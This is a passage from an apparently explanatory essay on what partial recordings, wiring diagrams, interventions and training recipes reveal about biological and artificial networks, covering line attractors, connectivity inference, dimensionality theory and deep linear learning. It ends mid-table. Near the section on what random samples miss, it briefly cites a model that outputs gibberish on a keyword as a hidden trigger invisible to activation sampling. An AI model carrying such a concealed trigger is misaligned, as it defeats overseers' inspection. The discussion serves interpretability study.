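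Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a standard linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings extremely well, but both were line attractors. A pattern that feeds back on itself with strength λ fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), where τ is the time constant of a single unit, so a pattern with a strength of 0.99 lasts 100 times longer than a single unit's activity. Earlier researchers had treated a network as an approximate line attractor if its slowest pattern lasted more than twice as long as the next slowest. That ratio was above 64 in both fitted models, but it is 1 in the real chain, where λ is 0 for every pattern.

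A network of two units shows how this happens. Each unit receives independent random noise of equal strength, and unit 2 also receives twice the activity of unit 1. Neither unit feeds back on itself. Suppose someone records only unit 2 and fits a model with a single unit that may feed back on itself. For unlimited recording time, Qian and colleagues' general formula gives a feedback strength of 2/3, and so a time constant of 3τ instead of τ. Unit 2 does change slowly, because fluctuations in unit 1 persist in it. The fitted model has no unit 1, so it can reproduce this slowness only through feedback. If one records both units, the same formula gives the correct connections.

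The error depends on the type of network. When every connection had an equal return connection, a 5% sample revealed a line attractor if there was one and did not produce a false one. So someone who already knew that the connections were symmetric could use the recordings to determine whether the network had a line attractor. In nonlinear networks with simple connectivity, models fitted to a subset of units could also have stable states and repeating cycles that the real network lacked.

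### Adding the wiring diagram

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar consider an analyst who knows every connection but not the properties of the individual units, such as their biases and their gains (how strongly each responds to its total input). This is roughly the position of a neuroscientist with a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. They built several "teacher" networks. Two were based on fruit-fly connectomes, one for the circuit that controls a larva's movements and one for the adult's sense of direction. They gave a "student" network the same connections as its teacher and adjusted the student's unit properties until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's units.

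The student then predicted the activity of the unrecorded units well above chance. A student with the same recordings but no connectome failed. The connectome may help so much because it supplies the weights, and a network of 1,000 fully connected units has a million weights but only 1,000 gains and 1,000 biases. The number of units one has to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network.

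The connectome is not sufficient by itself either. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarises earlier theory as showing that one wiring diagram often allows many kinds of dynamics, and that recordings from a few neurons can distinguish between them. The choice of units to record also matters. Suppose a signal x passes through two units in a row, with weights of 1 and unknown gains g₁ and g₂. Recording the second unit gives only the product g₁g₂, so the first unit's activity remains unknown. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which units to record to improve the predictions most.

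A wiring diagram can help even if it lacks the strengths of the connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared two models of a simulated zebrafish. One was given the connections that existed between two groups of neurons, but not their strengths, and the other was given neither. The first recovered both the signs of the connections and the pattern of their strengths. The second mostly missed them and relied on false connections within one of the groups. A list of connections rules out more possibilities when the connections are few, which fits the finding in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) that predicting activity from connectivity is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected.

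### Inferring connections from activity

Measuring connections in a brain is slow and expensive, so neuroscientists often try to infer them from activity. In 2020 Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete tested how well this works on a simulated ring of neurons, where each neuron has the same hat-shaped profile of connections to the neurons on either side. They varied the strength of the profile but kept its shape. The network mainly responds to its input when the connections are weak, and can hold a memory when they are strong.

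In a strongly connected network, a wide range of inference methods reported connections between neurons that were correlated but not connected, according to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are...* (2020). These errors remained even with unlimited data from every neuron. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes them to a mismatch between the real dynamics and the statistical model used for inference.

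Three units are enough to reproduce this kind of error. Let A take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. Units B and C each output |A| plus independent noise with the same variance as |A|, and B and C are not connected to each other. An analyst records all three units and tries to predict C from a weighted sum of A and B. The best weights are 0 for A and 1/2 for B, so the analyst could conclude that B drives C and that A does nothing. More data would only make the estimate of 1/2 more precise. If the analyst adds |A| to the model, it correctly gets a weight of 1, and the weight of B falls to 0.

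*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning and functional coupling* reports a similar problem in models of real recordings. When different parameter values fit the data equally well, the estimates tend to be wrong in a consistent direction instead of scattering more widely around the truth, so error bars would not reveal the problem.

Timing provides some of the missing information. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) show in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* that a direct connection between two neurons produces a fast peak in their correlation, while a path through other neurons produces a slower one. At high enough frequencies, only the pair's direct connections still affect the correlation, so one can infer them without recording the intermediate neurons or knowing the network's exact equations. In a simulated network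 of 1,000 neurons, Wakhloo and Mizera reconstructed connections from 5.6 hours of activity in 200 of the neurons.

This is compatible with Das and Fiete's result because the assumptions are different. Wakhloo and Mizera require steady activity without strong collective patterns, while a network that holds a memory around a ring depends on such a pattern. They also note that one network can be in either state depending on its input, so recordings of the same units can be sufficient in one state and not in the other. The simulations in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) support this. Reconstruction was most accurate where activity was most complex, except in highly modular networks, and the periods between network-wide bursts gave more reliable information than the bursts.

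### What an intervention adds

Recording every activation for every possible input still leaves some questions open. Suppose a network has two hidden units that both output x, and its own output is y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. The output is 6x whether the weights are 3 and 3 or 6 and 0, so networks with these weights have the same activations and outputs on every input. But if we hold h₂ at 0, the first network outputs 3x and the second still outputs 6x. The intervention reveals the difference because it lets h₁ and h₂ take different values, which no input can do.

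One could read the weights of an artificial network instead of stimulating it. A neuroscientist usually can't read the connection strengths in a brain, so stimulation may be the only practical way to learn them. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (Simeon, 2026) simulated networks of 12 units driven by an internal rhythm and tried to recover the weights from activity. With all the units recorded but none stimulated, the typical error per weight was above 4, far worse than the 0.54 from guessing. The rhythm alone produced only some of the possible patterns of activity, so the recordings contained little information about how the network would respond to the others. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03, but stimulation about four times stronger began to make the estimates worse.

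Das and Fiete's remedy for false connections is also an intervention. They propose suppressing the network with a simple, broad input, which doesn't require controlling neurons individually, and recording it just afterwards, while it is still far from its usual state. Medical Xpress quotes their conclusion that, with enough such data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates of the connections than sophisticated methods do on ordinary recordings.

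Stimulation can spoil recordings at the site where it is applied. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* handles this in recordings from electrodes inside human brains by ignoring the stimulated channels on each trial. The 2026 paper's guarantee of recovering the dynamics, up to a simple change of coordinates, then requires some data without active stimulation for every set of ignored channels, so passive recording and intervention complement each other.

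Interventions are also a good way to test a model fitted to passive recordings. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests such models on experiments that use light to control neurons. Standard recurrent networks predicted the effects of new interventions poorly, but some biological assumptions, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions in both simulated data and mice. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues more generally that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same observational data, so accurate prediction is weak evidence for any one of them.

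Agreement between fitted models is not much better evidence. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) fitted models to the input current and voltage of a simulated neuron whose equations are known. Adding current pathways to the models made their descriptions of the neuron's hidden state more alike, but did not show that they had recovered the neuron's dynamics.

### Combining partial recordings

An experimenter who can record only a few units at a time can still record different ones in each session. Most artificial networks give the same activations each time they receive the same input, so recordings of one unit at a time add up to a complete record.

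In a noisy system that never repeats itself exactly, recording two units separately cannot show whether they are active at the same time or at different times. Simeon's method therefore requires each pair of units to appear together in at least one session. It averages each pair's covariance over the sessions that include both units, then calculates all the weights from the combined table. Recording 12 units four at a time takes at least 11 sessions, since there are 66 pairs and each session covers six. In Simeon's simulations, the typical error per weight was 0.31 when each session covered a third of the units and 0.09 when it covered all of them, but covering more than about half the units reduced the error only slightly.

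Recording every pair of units is not always enough. If units A and B are independent random bits and C is A XOR B, each pair looks unrelated, but any two of the units determine the third. This dependence is visible only when all three are recorded together. Simeon's method avoids the problem by treating each unit's response as approximately linear, which makes pairwise statistics sufficient.

An easier question is whether partial recordings are enough to predict a network's outputs. In *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2018) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to predict their outputs from recordings of one hidden layer. They kept the total amount of data roughly fixed, so they could record one unit for 300,000 images or all 128 units for 2,300. With ten random subsets, each covering about a fifth of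 the layer, they predicted the outputs almost as well as with the whole layer. Using many smaller subsets could also make up for recording few units at a time, but a single small subset was not enough.

Every session in this experiment included all ten outputs, so hidden units were always recorded together with the values to be predicted. The result is also only about prediction. Arani and colleagues trained a new network to map the hidden activations to the outputs, and that network may not compute them the way the original's later layers do.

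### Identifying the learning rule

You generally can't tell from a network's final weights which learning rule produced them. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) asked which measurements taken during training would be enough to identify the rule. They trained 1,056 networks, using ten layouts, four tasks and four learning rules. Two of the rules, SGD with momentum and Adam, are versions of gradient descent that differ mainly in how they set the size of each step. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, send errors back through a separate set of weights.

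Researchers trained networks with four learning rules and saved each network 21 times during training. They calculated summary statistics, such as means and variances, for each layer's weights and activations, and for how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics. The best classifier rarely made a mistake with any of the three kinds of measurement, though guessing would be right only 25% of the time. Final accuracy would have been less useful for identifying the rule, because SGD with momentum and information alignment reached similar accuracy on one image task, yet the classifiers easily told them apart.

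The kinds of measurement differed more when the data were incomplete. Weights needed the fewest snapshots but were reliable only when measured with very little noise. Activations withstood noise and missing units best. Nayebi and colleagues tested samples containing as little as 0.003% of the units, roughly the fraction of a primate's visual cortex that a recording of several hundred neurons covers. With either kind of data, spreading a given number of snapshots over all of training worked better than taking them close together.

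The classifiers worked almost as well on layouts they had not seen, but less well on some new tasks. They also had only four rules to choose from, so they would have labeled a network trained with a fifth rule as one of those four. The measurements distinguish between the four rules but don't show that a brain uses any of them.

Knowing part of a network can make it easier to identify the network's learning rule. In a brain-machine interface, the experimenter chooses the weights that turn neural activity into an output such as cursor movement. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses these weights to predict how average hidden activity should change under supervised learning, which uses detailed errors, and under reinforcement learning, which uses only a reward. In simulated linear networks, comparing these predictions with the observed change identified the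 correct rule, as long as the weights that the supervised learner used to send errors back differed enough from the experimenter's. If the two sets of weights are the same, both rules predict much the same average change, and recording more units does not help distinguish them.

### Questions and sufficient measurements

The table lists measurements that were enough in the calculations and simulations above, along with the assumptions they relied on.

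| Question | Sufficient measurements | Assumption relied on | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the two weights in y = b·a·x? | One output and the hidden activation for the same nonzero input | No biases and exact readings | Outputs alone reveal only the product ab |
| Does a network remember by means of a line attractor? | Activity of 5% of the units | Every connection has an equal return connection | A feedforward chain looks like a line attractor |
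| What are the unrecorded units doing? | The wiring diagram and the activity of some units | The model has the right form, and enough suitable units are in the sample | The same recordings fail without the wiring diagram |
| Which of the recorded neurons connect directly? | Precise high-frequency correlations | Steady activity without strong collective patterns | In strongly recurrent networks, standard methods report false connections |
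| What are the weights, if one cannot record all the units at once? | Sessions that together cover every pair, with moderate random stimulation | Approximately linear responses | An internal rhythm alone leaves some patterns of activity untested |
| What does each of two units contribute if they always have the same activation? | The output while holding one of them fixed, or the weights | The intervention changes only the chosen unit directly | Recording every activation and output cannot separate them |
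| What will the outputs be, given a hidden layer's activations? | Many random subsets of the layer, each with all the outputs | The new inputs resemble the recorded ones | One small fixed subset is not enough |
| Which of four learning rules trained the network? | Summary statistics of activations at widely spaced times | The true rule is one of the four | Accuracy falls on some new tasks, and when the snapshots come from a different stage of training |

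## How many units have to be recorded?

Recording 5% of a network's units can lead to a wrong account of its dynamics, as the feedforward chain in the previous section showed. The same recording may still give an accurate picture of the activity, including how far apart the network's states are and what path the activity takes between them. In 2015, Gao and Ganguli asked how many neurons are enough for this more modest aim, and their answer does not depend on the number of neurons in the whole network.

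### Activity as a shape

At any moment, the activity of a network with three units is three numbers, which we can plot as a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the activity changes, the point traces a curve. If an experimenter varies two things, such as the direction of a movement and the time since it began, the points form a surface. For a network with a million units, the space has a million axes, but the curve or surface may bend in only a few directions.

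Principal component analysis finds these directions. It picks the direction in which the activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the variances along these directions are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, a common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio:

(μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variances give a dimensionality of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

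Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, compared 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys. The dimensionality of the recorded activity was usually far smaller than the number of recorded neurons. This could mean that the brain's activity is simple, that the tasks were simple, or that the experimenters recorded too few neurons to detect the other dimensions.

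### Why a simple task limits the dimensionality

Suppose a monkey takes about 600 milliseconds to reach for a target. Its neural activity changes smoothly, so the pattern becomes appreciably different only after some time τ. If τ is 126 milliseconds, fewer than five such periods fit into the reach, so the path traced by the activity can turn in a new direction only a few times.

Neuronal task complexity (NTC) extends this idea to tasks with several parameters, such as time and direction. If the task has K parameters, each with a range L and a correlation length λ (how far the parameter must change before the activity looks different), then

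NTC = C × (L₁ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × … × λ_K)

where C is (2/π) to the power K/2. The NTC is roughly the number of distinguishable patterns of activity that the task can produce.

Gao and colleagues proved that the dimensionality cannot exceed the NTC. They start by calculating the participation ratio from the similarity between the activity patterns at every pair of points in the task. The sum of the squared similarities is in the denominator, so the more alike the patterns are, the lower the dimensionality. They then remove, step by step, similarities between distant points in the task, differences in how fast the activity changes at different points, and interactions between the parameters. Each step can only raise the dimensionality or leave it the same. What remains depends only on the ranges and correlation lengths, and its dimensionality is the NTC.

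They applied this to recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys that reached in eight directions:

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation length in time | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length in angle | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

For monkey H, the NTC is (2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82), or 10.5. The dimensionality was much closer to this limit than to the number of recorded neurons, so the simple task and smooth activity are enough to explain why it was low. If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5.

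Nobody could test that directly, so Gao and colleagues instead discarded some of the neurons they had recorded. Leaving out two thirds of monkey H's neurons hardly changed the dimensionality measured for parts of the task, whereas analysing a shorter stretch of the reach lowered it roughly in proportion. But the dimensionality can be well below the NTC. In a simulated network of 400 units whose connections strongly amplified a few patterns, the NTC was 102 and the dimensionality only 40. Such a gap would show that something about the network, besides the task and the smoothness of its activity, was limiting the dimensionality.

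### Why a sample of units preserves the shape

To know what a shape looks like, we need the distances between its points, not just the number of directions it bends in. The squared distance between two patterns of activity is the sum, over all units, of the squared difference in each unit's activation. If many units contribute to this sum, we can estimate it from a random sample of units.

The accuracy of a distance estimated from a sample of units, like the accuracy of a poll, depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. If the differences follow a bell curve, the typical error with M units is 1/√(2M), which is 10% for 50 units and 5% for 200, whether the network has a hundred thousand units or a billion.

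Recording a sample of the units works only if the activity is spread across them. Gao and colleagues compare recording to looking at a shadow of the curve that the activity traces in a space with one axis per unit. If the curve runs at an angle to all the axes, its shadow is similar whichever units one records. But if it runs mostly along one unit's axis, leaving that unit out of the sample removes nearly all of the curve's shape from the shadow.

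Mathematicians have studied a closely related procedure, random projection, which records random weighted sums of all the units. If the shape has no special orientation relative to the units' axes, recording M random units is equivalent to recording M such sums. According to *Random projections of random manifolds* (Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli, 2016), the chance that a single distance is wrong by more than a fraction ε is at most 2e^(−Mε²/4) for small ε.

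Because this chance falls exponentially with M, recording a few more units preserves many more distances. A smooth surface has infinitely many pairs of points, but neighbouring pairs have nearly the same error, so only the number of distinguishable patterns matters. The number of units needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the NTC. Halving the error takes four times as many units, because M appears only in the product Mε².

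### The formula and a correction

Gao and Ganguli's formula from 2015 is

M ≥ (1/ε) · K · log(NTC)

where ε is the largest fractional error allowed in any distance on the surface. For two task parameters, an error of 10% and an NTC of 1,000, it gives about 138 units with natural logarithms. Doubling the NTC adds about 14.

However, the error should be squared. It is squared in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013), in Lahiri and colleagues' paper, and in the full theory of 2017. Gao and colleagues fitted the remaining constants to simulations of random smooth surfaces and obtained

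M = (log(NTC) + 3.5K) / ε²

The same case now needs about 1,390 units, and doubling the NTC adds about 69. The two formulas differ most when the error has to be small:

| Largest error allowed | Units by the 2015 formula | Units by the 2017 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46 | 155 |
| 20% | 69 | 348 |
| 10% | 138 | 1,390 |
| 5% | 276 | 5,560 |

Gao and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, and base 10 would give 1,000 units instead of 1,390. Lahiri and colleagues use natural logarithms, and the similar formula they fitted gives about 1,330 units if their measure of the surface's size is also 1,000. With either base, the 2015 figure is several times too low. The corrected requirement still grows slowly with complexity, since raising the NTC from a thousand to a million increases it only from 1,390 to about 2,080 units.

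These numbers are estimates for typical random surfaces, with a 95% chance that the worst error stays within the limit. Lahiri and colleagues' theoretical bound is about 100 times looser than their simulations. The theory also includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of units. Gao and colleagues dropped this term because the error in their simulations stopped growing once the network had about 10,000 units.

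To test the theory on real neurons, they treated the 109 neurons of monkey H, and the 42 of monkey G, as the whole network. They drew random subsets and measured how much each one distorted the path of the activity during stretches of a reach. For a given distortion, the number of neurons needed rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the stretch's duration, as the formula predicts. Random neurons also did almost as well as random weighted sums of all the neurons, which shows that the recorded activity was not strongly aligned with single neurons. The test covers only one parameter, time, because the monkeys reached in just eight separate directions. It also cannot show what activity in the rest of the motor cortex a sample of 109 neurons misses.

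### Noisy recordings without repetition

So far, the recordings are averages over many repetitions of a movement, which remove most of the noise. In a more complex task, an animal may never do exactly the same thing twice. Gao and Ganguli therefore also considered M noisy neurons recorded over P trials, each with a different stimulus. Here K stands for the number of dimensions in which the noise-free activity lies, and SNR for each neuron's signal-to-noise ratio. They found that one can recover the dimensionality and decode single trials if, roughly,

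M > K, P > K, and SNR · √(MP) > K

If K is 20 and SNR is 0.05, √(MP) has to exceed 400, which takes about 400 neurons and 400 trials. Extra trials can make up for missing neurons because both help average out the noise. By this rule, 200 neurons and 800 trials are as good as 400 of each.

The rule is a simplification for when M and P are much larger than K. The full condition, which Gao and Ganguli also give, requires about 800 neurons and 800 trials in this example, or about 430 neurons and 1,600 trials. The total number of neurons in the network makes little difference as long as it is large.

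They checked the theory by simulating a network of 5,000 neurons with K = 20 and a much better SNR of 5. The full condition correctly predicted the boundary between accurate and inaccurate results. For this network, about 75 neurons and 75 trials are enough. In a second simulation, also with 5,000 neurons, they recovered a linear network's dynamics from its spontaneous activity, with recording time in place of trials. The network's connections confined that activity to six dimensions, so the result does not extend to every network.

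### Dimensionality that keeps growing

If brain activity had only ten or twenty dimensions, recording a few hundred neurons would always be enough. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, began planning a test of this after hearing Ganguli present the theory in 2015, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*. The resulting paper, *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, by Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), reported recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex.

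In one experiment, mice saw 2,800 natural images, each at least twice. Noise differs between two showings of an image, so any variation that the two responses share must come from the image. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* summarises the result as a dimensionality of about 1,000. With only 32 images, the dimensionality was about 30.

The variances fell slowly, with the nth direction having roughly 1/n times the variance of the first. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar pattern in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. In such data, no cutoff separates the important directions from the negligible ones.

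In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons* (2024), Jason Manley and colleagues found that the dimensionality of activity across the mouse cortex kept growing with the number of neurons recorded, with no sign of a limit. Half of the variance was in 16 dimensions related to behaviour. The many other dimensions had no obvious connection with what the mice were doing or sensing.

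The results with images are compatible with Gao and colleagues' theory. For a set of separate stimuli, the NTC is the number of stimuli, so responses to 32 images can have at most 32 dimensions, while responses to 2,800 images can have many more. This supports their advice to make tasks more complex instead of only recording more neurons. Manley and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the theory, which covers averaged responses in one well-mixed brain region. Their recordings covered many regions, and much of the activity was not tied to any task the experimenters set.

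Another reply is that the usual measure of dimensionality grows with the sample even when the true value does not. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, under certain conditions, the measured participation ratio follows approximately

1/measured ≈ 1/stimuli + 1/units + 1/true

If a network's true dimensionality is 50, measuring it with 200 stimuli and 100 units gives a value of about 29. With 1,000 units, the value rises to about 38, although the network is the same. Both values are too low because the calculation compares some units and stimuli with themselves. Chun and colleagues removed these self-comparisons, and their corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they varied the number of neurons, including in Stringer and colleagues' recordings.

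This does not settle the dispute, because the participation ratio gives little weight to weak directions. Suppose there are 1,000 directions with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The participation ratio is 34, but covering 95% of the variance takes 688 directions. With 10,000 directions, the participation ratio rises only to 58, while the number needed for 95% rises to about 6,100. A researcher using the first measure could reasonably report that dimensionality is levelling off, while one using the second could report that it is still climbing. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* also finds that dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but notes that this may not hold for every measure.

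How much the weak directions matter depends on the question. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that tens of neurons are enough to identify the strongest patterns that neurons share. Telling apart very similar stimuli takes more neurons. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analysed recordings of about 20,000 mouse neurons responding to stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. Information about the tilt kept growing with the number of neurons included in the analysis.

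### Sampling an artificial network

Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can record all its units, so choosing the inputs is usually harder than choosing the units. Chun and colleagues measured the dimensionality of the layers of Llama 3, a language model, by recording all 4,096 units in every layer on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the number of sentences changed the results a lot, but correcting for the number of units made almost no difference. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected measure was far too low and hid some of the differences between layers. The corrected measure rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

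It is still useful to know when a subset of units is enough, since storing every activation for millions of texts is expensive. The formulas based on the NTC are hard to apply to a language model, because texts do not vary smoothly along a few known parameters. We can instead treat the texts as separate points. Lahiri and colleagues give the standard result for this case, which is that

M = (8 ln P + 4 ln(2/δ)) / ε²

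random weighted sums are enough to keep all the distances between P points within a small error ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 texts, an error of 20% and a probability of 95%, this gives about 1,750, which is less than half of a Llama 3 layer. For a million texts it gives about 3,130. These are safe upper limits for weighted sums, but for single units they hold only if the activity is spread out.

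The same reasoning applies to comparisons between networks. One way to compare two networks is to list the distances between all pairs of inputs in each and check whether the same pairs are close together in both. A subset of units that approximately preserves the distances also approximately preserves the comparison, but it tends to make the networks look less alike than they are. Suppose two networks have identical lists of distances, and we record 50 random units from each. Each list then has its own random errors of about 10%, so the two no longer agree perfectly. A low similarity score from a small sample may therefore be due more to these sampling errors than to real differences between the networks.

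We also have less reason to expect spread-out activity in artificial networks. Gao and colleagues suggest that brains may have evolved it because each cortical neuron receives signals from only about 10,000 others, and that sample has to reflect the state of a much larger circuit. Fully connected layers don't have this constraint, because every unit receives input from the whole previous layer.

### What a random sample can miss

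Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and two inputs differ in the activation of only one of them. A random sample of 1,390 units misses that unit 86% of the time, and the two inputs then seem identical. When the sample includes it, scaling up from the sample gives a distance between the two inputs' activations that is 2.7 times too large. If the inputs differ in five units, the sample still misses all of them 47% of the time.

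The number of units that have to be recorded varies greatly between networks. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, most hidden units followed one of five frequencies. If about the same number of units follow each frequency, a random sample of 50 units will almost certainly include several for each. In the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand, six units follow the ball and predict where it will land. A small random sample would probably miss most of these units, and therefore the main idea of the program.

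Brains also contain decisive neurons. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes a recording of about 150 neurons in a leech. Their combined activity predicted whether the leech would swim or crawl, and did so earlier than any single neuron's activity. Yet stimulating one neuron could bias the decision towards crawling. A recording without that neuron might still have predicted the decision, but nobody could have discovered the neuron's influence from it.

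Gao and colleagues simulated intermediate cases by gradually concentrating the activity in fewer units. The number of units needed still grew only with the logarithm of the complexity, but it started higher and rose faster. Someone who can record every unit at least briefly can check for this concentration by measuring how much of each activity pattern comes from its most active unit.

Rare features cause a different failure, which recording more units cannot fix. The model that produces gibberish in response to a keyword may show nothing unusual in any unit until somebody types the keyword. A single appearance of the keyword in a large set of texts barely affects the dimensionality. For example, adding a direction with a variance of 0.0001 to 20 directions with a variance of 1 raises the participation ratio from 20 to 20.0002.

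Even a perfect record of the distances does not reveal the mechanism. Suppose two inputs produce totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a layer of two units, before the ReLU. In another network, the same inputs produce (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same points rotated by 45 degrees. The distance between the two points is 1.41 in both networks. The ReLU leaves the first network's totals unchanged, but it turns the −0.71 in the second network into 0, which halves the distance. Someone who knew only the distances before the ReLU could not predict this, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately and the distances do not show each unit's total.

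Gao and colleagues accept a similar limit for brains. Mixed, spread-out activity makes the overall shape easy to recover from a few neurons, but it also makes it hard to say what any one neuron does. They doubt that understanding every neuron is still a useful goal in such regions, and recommend studying the collective activity instead. In an artificial network, researchers can pursue both goals, because every unit and weight remains available after the sample has shown the overall shape.

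## How much can be predicted from the task and the training procedure alone?

One can study what produced a trained network instead of measuring the network itself. This recipe has four parts: the network's layout, the training data, the measure of error, and the learning rule that changes the weights. Lillicrap and Kording think the recipe is what we currently understand best. The papers that introduced the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo describe the layout, error measure and learning rule in a few equations. They only refer to the data, which supply most of the information in the weights and which nobody could convey in full to another person. Someone who knows the recipe can adapt it to other tasks, which is hard to do with only the layout and weights, since these allow little except running the network on its original task.

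Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same approach to brains. They think neuroscientists should concentrate on large-scale anatomy and the rules by which connections change. The exact connection between two particular neurons is probably a result of learning, so we can learn less from it about how brains in general come to work.

The training procedure, if it includes the random seed and every example, completely determines the network, because running it again produces the same one. But rerunning it is only another simulation, and Feynman's criterion requires working out something about the trained network with less effort than training it. Researchers have done this in several cases, and each time they needed a summary of the data as well as the code.

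### A network whose training can be solved exactly

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations for how deep linear networks learn. These networks have hidden layers but no ReLU, so their layers are equivalent to a single layer. They still learn differently from a single-layer network because the weights of successive layers are multiplied together.

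Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to learn two items. Item one has input (1, 0) and correct output (2.5, 1.5), and item two has input (0, 1) and correct output (1.5, 2.5). We can split these data into two modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The first mode, with a strength of 4, captures what the items share, which is an output of 2 in both places. The second, with a strength of 1, captures how they differ, since each item's output is 0.5 above that shared value in one place and 0.5 below it in the other. For larger datasets, a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, finds the modes from the correlations between inputs and outputs.

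Let s be the strength of a mode, a the weight from its input pattern into the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. Gradient descent with small steps then gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The term s − ab is the part of the mode that the network has yet to learn. Each weight grows in proportion to the other one, so learning is slow while both are small. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

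τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ = 0.001 for both modes, the network learns as follows:

| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 | Output for item one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.01 | 0.86, 0.85 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 2.03, 1.97 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 2.14, 1.86 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 2.37, 1.63 |
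| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 2.48, 1.52 |

The strong mode is half learned after 1.04τ and the weak one after 3.45τ, which is 3.3 times as long. The strength s multiplies the time in the exponent, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and the ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights get smaller. At 2τ the network has learned what the items have in common but gives almost the same output for both. With only one hidden unit, training would stop there, because such a network keeps only the strongest mode.

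The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights already line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues found that it was also a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights. They then trained a nonlinear network on 32 items related like the branches of a family tree, each with 1,000 features. Its learning curves were similar, though the researchers expected this similarity to depend on the problem. According to *Neural networks* (2023), the same team later used deep linear networks to reproduce several findings about how children learn concepts, such as that they learn broad distinctions before finer ones.

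The calculation uses only the correlations between inputs and outputs, so it cannot explain learning that depends on anything else, such as learning XOR. If we write XOR's inputs and outputs as −1 and 1, neither input is correlated with the output, so every mode has a strength of zero and a linear network has nothing to learn. A ReLU network can learn XOR, but these equations do not describe how. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to ReLU networks through modules made of linear networks. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the linear solution to a simplified model of learning to predict the next word.

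### Working out the shape of the activations in advance

A language model learns to predict the next symbol in a text. If we know the process that generated the text, we can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and then look for it in the model's activations.

Suppose a source prints 0, then 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and keeps repeating these three steps. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can assign each step a probability of being next, and these probabilities together form the observer's belief state. After each new symbol, the observer multiplies each step's probability by the chance that the step would print that symbol, moves each result to the following step, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

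| Symbols seen | "Print 0" is next | "Print 1" is next | "Print a random digit" is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
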